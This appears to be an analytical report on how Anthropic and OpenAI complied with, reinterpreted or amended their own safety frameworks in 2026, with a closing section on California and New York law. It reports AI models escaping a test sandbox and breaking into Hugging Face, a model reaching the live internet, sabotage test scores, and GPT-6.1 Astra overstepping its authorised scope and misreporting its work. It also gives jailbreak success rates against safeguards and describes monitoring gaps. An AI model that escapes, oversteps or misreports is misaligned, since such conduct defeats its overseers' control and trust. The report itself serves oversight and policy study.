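Some outsiders had access to the model before Anthropic announced its partner programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that day with the system card, describes a release to "a small set of external customers via a limited research access program" after the internal deployment. The announcement named a group of launch partners and mentioned about 40 additional organisations with access. It also included testimonials from some launch partners, who had evidently used the model already.

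### Whether access for partners was public deployment

The critic's stronger charge is that Anthropic should have published its risk discussion when the first partners got access, several weeks before 7 April. In the system card, Anthropic cites the duty to discuss a significantly more capable model as part of its reasoning about the release, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment even though no ordinary customer could use the model. The critic argued that if giving 40 organisations access counts as public deployment, no principled definition excludes the earlier access given to launch partners. The critic thought the natural line was between use inside Anthropic and use by anyone outside it.

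Others replied that "publicly deploy" most naturally means giving access to the general public. On that reading, the duty never arose, and Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily. The paragraph in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when the company still planned a general release. The objection is that this reading leaves a gap in the policy, which covers public and internal models but has no separate category for a model given to selected outsiders. Another participant, less concerned with which reading is best, argued that a company shouldn't be able to defend itself with the ambiguity of its own promises.

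The system card supports both sides. In it, Anthropic restates the duty as applying "if we release a model", without mentioning the public, and says a little earlier that it decided to release Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. Together, these passages favour the critic. But in a footnote, the company says that "the model has not been released". Anthropic doesn't seem to have settled on one meaning of "release", which makes an oversight more likely than a deliberate evasion.

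If the critic is right, Anthropic deviated by publishing the discussion late, and how much the delay mattered depends on what the discussion contained. Anthropic judged the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". For some weeks, then, partners used the model while outsiders could not examine the reasoning behind that judgement. The delay mattered more than it would have for an ordinary product because the partners' software runs on a great many other people's computers.

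### When the thirty days began

The second charge concerns the model's use inside Anthropic. The policy gives the company 30 days to publish its discussion, starting when it determines that the model is risky enough to belong in a Risk Report, but sets no date for that determination. Anthropic published on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. If it made the determination on the first day, the deadline fell around 25 March and the company missed it by nearly two weeks. If it made the determination after about 8 March, or never made it, the publication was in time.

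Whether Mythos Preview met the condition depends on what "significant" means. If a risk is very low but higher than before, the increase may be significant without the risk itself being significant. The critic consulted Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which found a strong case that Mythos Preview qualified. The critic was less sure and called the wording too ambiguous to settle the question.

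The 24-hour review somewhat strengthens the critic's case, because the condition covers models that "could pose" significant risks, and Anthropic was worried enough about what this one might do to hold a kind of review it had never held before. However, the model passed that review. Under the policy, using a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets the condition. Anthropic's risk update describes heavy use for coding, data generation and other work as an autonomous agent, which is close to that kind of research but doesn't clearly qualify.

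Anthropic's first Risk Report also seems to have come out on 24 February, so if internal use began earlier that day and the model met the condition, the report should have covered it. Some people suspected that the company had arranged the dates to avoid this, but one commenter pointed out that a company with that aim would have waited until the 25th to begin internal use.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered either charge in public. The critic thought the details mattered little for the risk of catastrophe and were mainly useful as evidence of whether the company can write and follow a checklist, since a company that fails on easy items may also fail on hard ones.

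The errors Anthropic itself disclosed seem more serious than anything in the dispute. In the risk update, it reports finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. In the system card, it adds that oversights discovered late in the evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how well it could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The errors in testing and monitoring bear much more directly on whether the model was safe than the disputed dates do. The critic could find those dates by comparing public documents, but nobody outside the company could have found the errors if Anthropic had not disclosed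 them.

### How Anthropic handles reports of noncompliance

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy for reporting suspected breaches of the RSP, and it published the policy on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions are useful when the RSP's wording is disputed. For example, an employee could have asked whether the research access programme counted as public deployment before the programme began. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the policy covers only the RSP and leaves other misconduct and breaches of law to separate policies.

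The main duties are in version 3.0 of the RSP. Employees may report anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, but must also be able to report to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must then investigate promptly, record what it finds and, if it substantiates the report, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

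The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. It receives prompt notice only if the company finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. In that case, the company may also tell the public but doesn't have to.

This is a materiality threshold for telling the board, and it leaves open whether a deviation should delay a release. Anthropic called the risk minimal for all four lapses of 2024, so under these rules the board would have learned of them in a quarterly update. A late risk discussion for Mythos Preview would probably also have gone into a quarterly update. That update can arrive nearly three months after a report, and by then the company may have released the model and begun testing its successor.

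The threshold works least well for omitted tests, because nobody can know how much a test matters without running it. If an employee reported that testers had left out best-of-N, a cautious investigator would order the fuller test before answering, though the policy doesn't require it. An investigator in a hurry could write that the risk of a large underestimate is low, as Anthropic did in 2024.

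The Responsible Scaling Officer also has conflicting roles. The officer approves model deployments, receives reports of noncompliance and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In a case like Mythos Preview, the officer who approved the partners' access might also rule on whether that access was public deployment. The alternative recipients for these reports only partly solve this problem, because the policy gives none of them the power to interpret its text.

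Two other checks depend less on one person. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, although the reviewer does not assess whether the outcomes were safe. Each Risk Report must also describe "noteworthy" departures from the safeguards in the previous report and what they mean for the overall risk. This creates a public record of deviations without delaying releases, but Anthropic decides which ones are noteworthy.

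### Amending the policy instead of breaking it

Anthropic has amended the RSP eight times, with changes ranging from correcting ambiguities to abandoning the policy's central promise. The table lists the changes that matter most for compliance.

| Version | Effective date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer test interval; informal estimates in place of the sixfold buffer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Dropped the commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one |
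| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge; introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
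| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised a weapons threshold and the duty to publish between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Let Risk Reports describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication |

The board approves amendments after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so an amendment can apply without advance public notice. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the slow amendment procedure that a strict gate needs.

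The May 2025 amendment is the hardest to judge. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3, its third and stricter level of safeguards. The security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop many kinds of attackers from stealing the model's weights, but it already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Shortly before releasing the model, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

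Anthropic explained its reasoning in the changelog. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections, and the company thought a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. It considered the risk from employees small because few of them could steal the weights. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unprotected copy, so the argument depends on how likely such a leak is, and Anthropic gave no estimate of that.

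The timing of the amendment is not evidence that Opus 4 would have failed the old requirement, although it looks bad. Anthropic's security may have met both versions. After the amendment, compliance no longer depended on meeting the old version, and the public never learned whether Anthropic had met it. If Anthropic had instead kept the requirement and granted itself a waiver for one model, it would have had to say whether it met the old standard, and the exception would not have applied to later models.

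### Version 3.0 and the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped this pledge and moved many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections. If it has a model able to automate AI research and a clear lead over competitors, it also commits to delaying development for as long as it believes the lead is significant.

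The company's main reason is competition. It argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a second reason. Reaching a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Strict rules can therefore make developers less honest when they assess their own models.

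Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but became more favourable as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge made doing so more damaging to the company's reputation. But they doubt that the company would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than retaining a promise that nobody will honour. They also value the openness of the new reports, although the company still largely grades itself.

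The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change beforehand but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder both among developers and with governments. This disagreement is partly about what the old pledge was for. If it was meant to make Anthropic stop, it was of little use once the company had decided not to, but if outsiders relied on it to decide whether to join, fund or trust the company, withdrawing it did harm regardless of what Anthropic would have done at the threshold.

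Version 3.0 also changed what can count as a deviation from the RSP, because it has fewer binding safeguards and a larger share of the remaining commitments concern what Anthropic publishes and when. The Mythos dispute was about two such commitments, and a strict gate that enforced both would only have made the company publish its reasoning sooner. Anthropic lists its wider safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken these goals just because it can't achieve them, but it has made no similar promise about amendments to the RSP itself.

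### Edits after Mythos Preview

Anthropic also declined to apply one of its thresholds literally when it assessed Mythos Preview. The RSP threshold covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams create new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed this threshold because they make such teams more productive in general. The company said this reading was remote from the danger it had in mind, concluded that the model did not pass the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

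Anthropic changed the threshold in version 3.3. To meet it, a model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. That is harder for a model to meet, but the amendment also made the threshold stricter in another respect by including weapons with consequences merely comparable to COVID-19. The amendment was better than the insider footnote in one way, because Anthropic had publicly explained the problem seven weeks earlier. Readers could therefore see how the old text applied to an actual model and why the company wanted to change it.

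The company was less open about the clauses in the dispute. The critic noticed that five days before the announcement, version 3.1 had changed the comparison for internal models from Anthropic's public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report. In its summary of that version, Anthropic described other clarifications and otherwise mentioned only smaller edits for style and clarity. If the 30 days had started in February, the change came too late to affect the disputed deadline.

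Anthropic rewrote both clauses again in version 3.3. By version 3.4, apparently the latest, an internal model triggers the 30-day duty if it could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. This settles one of the ambiguities by requiring a significant increase in risk rather than a significant absolute level. The clause no longer covers chemical and biological risks from internal models. Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which deals with the problem of the shared date by allowing a Risk Report to leave out a model that the company first used on the day of publication.

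Two of the critic's complaints still apply. Version 3.4 does not define public deployment, so the next release to selected partners could start the same argument. It also sets no deadline for deciding whether an internal model is risky enough to require a discussion, so Anthropic controls when the 30 days begin. The same version cut the required readership of the fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, but fewer employees can now compare the full report with what the company did.

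## OpenAI in 2026: a disputed safeguard and a withheld release

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, although critics said the company had skipped a safeguard required by its own framework. The dispute was about how to read one table in the framework. In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell somewhat short in tests of whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI had never written the standards it used for this decision into the framework.

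### How the Preparedness Framework gates a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

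Before a release, staff run automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

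The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group's input. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

| Step | Fixed requirement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Every covered model takes the automated tests before deployment | Whether the evidence as a whole shows that it reached a threshold |
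| High level | Safeguards are in place before deployment | Whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards | What the standard should contain |
| Decision | The group's recommendations go to leadership | Whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Disclosure | For major deployments, OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning | What to redact |

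The fixed requirements mostly ensure that tests take place and reports reach the right people. How dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work are matters of judgement. OpenAI describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative, and the advisory group is supposed to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. A strict gate could therefore enforce most of the fixed requirements without establishing whether a release was safe.

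One clause in OpenAI's safety framework sets limits in advance on lowering safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

### A precaution and some tolerated jailbreaks

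GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests. In the most realistic set, which uses simulated networks, it solved 80% of the scenarios (12 of 15), compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three sets necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The company was not certain that the model had reached the High level, but applied the corresponding safeguards because it could not rule that out.

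The safeguards against misuse then passed the release gate with known weaknesses. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a safeguard. Of the 21 attempts they submitted against the filter meant to catch dangerous hacking requests, six worked on every test case and 14 more worked on most of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built another jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of the forbidden requests OpenAI had supplied.

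OpenAI called the jailbreaks its testers had found "not blocking" and promised to fix them. It pointed to its other protections, including the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the company's power to ban accounts. OpenAI was applying a materiality threshold. It knew of a shortfall, recorded it and released the model because it thought the remaining protection was enough. Outsiders can object that it is not hard to assemble a team of attackers who will spend ten hours on the task, but only because the company published the figures.

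### Two readings of one table

The dispute was about a different safeguard, protection against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions. For each threshold, OpenAI's framework has a table with one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards. The safeguards column for High cybersecurity requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

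OpenAI mentions autonomy in the risk column, where it explains that a model able to get around its monitoring or its sandboxes (sealed computing environments) could compromise the company's control over every other risk. It says this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

OpenAI said in a note in the system card that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and would make this more explicit in future versions. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

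The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without a required safeguard (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework and that it was confident it had complied with the law, including SB 53. SB 53 allows fines for breaking a published framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

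OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule. The framework has no such safeguard for High biological ability or High self-improvement, and in the cybersecurity row the safeguard addresses the danger involving autonomy. But the literal text supports the critics. An appendix lists several ways to satisfy the misalignment requirement, including showing through testing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. This option would be unnecessary if the requirement never applied to models without that autonomy.

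The two readings differ most in where they place the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by demonstrating in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't have to demonstrate anything unless it found that the model had autonomy. It assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. That seems inconsistent with its more cautious approach to cyber ability in the same release, where it assumed High ability because it couldn't rule it out.

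OpenAI presented the note as a statement of what the rule had always meant, so it is also neither a waiver nor an amendment. If readers accept that, there was never a deviation to record. Companies will sometimes need to clarify bad drafting, but a clarification that appears on release day and favours release deserves more suspicion than one published a month earlier.

### Autonomy measured by proxy

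OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the new model lacked this capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove this without better tests. It said an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

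The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI took the simulated-network results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tested it on.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly. But it scored 0.88 out of 1 when told to sabotage another model's training, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI gave for not applying the misalignment safeguard.

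OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but only after the fact. It said the monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave, but acknowledged that this was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment because the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI omitted a required protection, and neither side could measure how much the omission mattered.

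In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address Californian and European law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety practice. The new framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The disputed safeguard concerns internal use, so its legal status may now depend on which cases the new framework covers.

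### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a pair of its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. The two had reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

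OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If the model also had long-range autonomy, the company's own February reading required the misalignment safeguard for large-scale internal use. The argument over wording therefore no longer helped OpenAI, and the issue was whether the safeguard existed.

In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

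OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weaker evidence than catching a new escape, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had happened. Still, the alert came early enough that live monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, which gives some idea of the cost of stricter compliance.

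The break-in shows that the danger behind the disputed safeguard is real, but complying with the rule might not have prevented it. The rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and the agents escaped during an evaluation, so a company could have complied fully and still left its tests unmonitored.

The break-in weakens confidence in OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe without the safeguard, since the company has admitted to underestimating a later model. It does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because the models involved were newer and at least one was considerably more capable.

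A September incident tested the new monitoring rules. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was a highest-priority one, staff overran the limit by about two hours. Such a delay would look minor on a form, but the model in July had needed only about a day and a half to get from its escape to the breach.

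How OpenAI organises the staff who assess these risks is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The first Critical model

Several experts told Nolan that the models in the July break-in appeared to have reached the Critical level. If they had, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards. Johnston agreed but thought the point could be disputed, because one version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the attack had demonstrated them. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

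In early August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but other work on Astra continued under tighter controls.

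The framework requires a "halt", but OpenAI slowed down instead. Whether this was a deviation depends partly on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, as it did in practice for the High threshold in February. It also depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical standard, because the halt lasts only until then. A reader can't determine this from the framework, because version 2 leaves that standard to be written later.

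On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the framework has no pass mark for either test, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% met the requirement.

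In version 2, OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update doesn't appear to have come in time. This may not count as a deviation, since OpenAI stated an expectation, not a promise. Even so, it made its first Critical release decision without a published Critical standard.

### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, news broke that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. According to Mint, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission or used external tools when that was unsafe.

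OpenAI had also been trying to fix what Jain called laziness, where a model gives up when a task gets difficult. A model trained to persist may also be more likely to continue past a limit it should respect, and the company had to choose between the two problems.

The decision to withhold the release was a judgement on the merits. Version 2 of the framework sets no score for asking permission or reporting honestly, though it lists following instructions among the ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for obeying restrictions and deceiving users, so OpenAI could compare the new model with the one already on sale. It may also have had internal pass marks. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* quotes Jain describing the standard for models that reach users as "an extremely high bar", but without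 a published pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the model came to meeting it.

GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have passed a simple checklist of the framework's fixed requirements, provided the tests had been run and the reports written. On the critics' reading, the same checklist would have restricted the internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI was therefore stricter than its written rules with Astra and arguably more lenient with Codex. The break-in between the two decisions may explain much of the difference.

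A sound release decision also depends on choosing the right tests. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK's AI Security Institute later reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two sets of tests measured different situations, so both findings can be true, but a model that passes its developer's tests can still do worse on another organisation's.

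Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have delayed the next Astra model by weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers a new Astra model. If that model came out the same day, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. GPT-6.1 Astra itself was apparently never released, since OpenAI still cited it on 18 November as an example of a model it had held back.

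OpenAI has not published an estimate of the delay's financial cost. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says that a separate decision, to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, hurt its competitive position. The benefit of withholding the model is just as hard to measure, because nobody knows what the model would have done if customers had used it.

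### Safety cases instead of checklists

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different way to decide whether work on a model may go ahead. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

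*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires a safety case to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. By either standard, a reviewer asks whether the conclusion still follows from the evidence after a deviation. A missing signature usually doesn't affect the argument, but one of its main claims may lose its only support if a test is missing.

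Suppose Heron's developer wants to show that the model has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a serious break-in. The argument has three parts: Heron probably can't do it, probably wouldn't try, and would probably be stopped. The table uses invented numbers and multiplies the chances that each part fails.

| Situation | Able | Would try if able | Monitoring fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
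| Complete evidence | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| One ability test skipped | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Test skipped, better monitoring | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Complete evidence, monitoring only after the fact | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1% |

Skipping the test pushes the risk over the limit, but better monitoring brings it back under. A checklist would reject both releases because both skipped the test. It might also pass the last release, which has by far the highest risk, if it required monitoring but didn't require that the monitoring be able to stop the model. A safety case thus has a materiality threshold built in, and the developer has to explain why each gap is tolerable.

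The result depends on someone's estimate that skipping the test raises the chance from 10% to 30% and not to 60%, and that person usually works for the developer. The three chances may also be linked, because a model able to break into another company is probably better at evading a monitor. If so, multiplying them understates the risk. A team that wants to release can nearly always find another argument to cover a gap in its case, whereas a checklist would still show that the test was missing.

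A safety case would have shifted the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute from the columns of a table to the model itself. OpenAI would have had to state openly that safe internal use depended on the model's lack of autonomy and low tendency to misbehave, because the monitoring couldn't stop misbehavior. Reviewers could then have asked whether TerminalBench and expert opinion were enough to support the claim about autonomy, though they might still have disagreed about how much certainty to demand.

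OpenAI had begun using safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. In August the company had promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but version 2 still seems to be current, including the wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in February. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI revised a different document in October, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

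OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar gate for the whole industry. InfoCom reported on 1 December that they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed level of ability. The leaders would base those levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. For the first level, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

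An agreed number would reduce disputes about when the duty begins, but not about what counts as adequate. The number itself may be hard to agree on. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them with internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

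## What the law treats as a violation

Safety frameworks have been legally enforceable in California since January 2026, so the watchdog that accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex also accused it of breaking the law. New York will make frameworks enforceable in January 2027 and Illinois in January 2028. In all three states, any failure to follow a framework is formally a violation, but officials can treat small failures leniently. The European Union's code of practice sets fixed conditions for release and permits some deviations in advance.

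### California's strict duty and graduated penalty

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. No word such as "substantially" qualifies the duty to comply. Under section 22757.15, a developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that the failure harmed or misled anyone.

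Legislators did use the word "material" elsewhere. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. It must also publish and justify any "material modification" of the framework within 30 days. The legislature did not limit the duty to comply in the same way, which supports a strict reading.

The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. It protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, announces that it has run every required test, then discovers that one set of results came from a different model. The exception may excuse the announcement, but not the missing test.

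The penalty allows for some tolerance because it depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum, so a court could impose a nominal sum for a late signature. Only the attorney general can sue, and he may decide that a small lapse isn't worth a lawsuit. A developer can't know in advance which lapses he will ignore, just as the nursing home in Chicago couldn't know whether the next inspector would cite it for the shared toilet.

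The penalty section also has no rule for counting violations. If a framework requires three tests before release and the developer skips them all, a court could find one failure to comply, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or three, with a maximum of $3 million.

SB 53 doesn't make compliance with the framework a condition of release. The nearest thing to a gate is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. A developer that disclosed a missing test in this report and released the model the same day would probably meet its duty to report but violate its duty to comply with the framework.

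### Where New York's wording differs

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026), so a first violation can now cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

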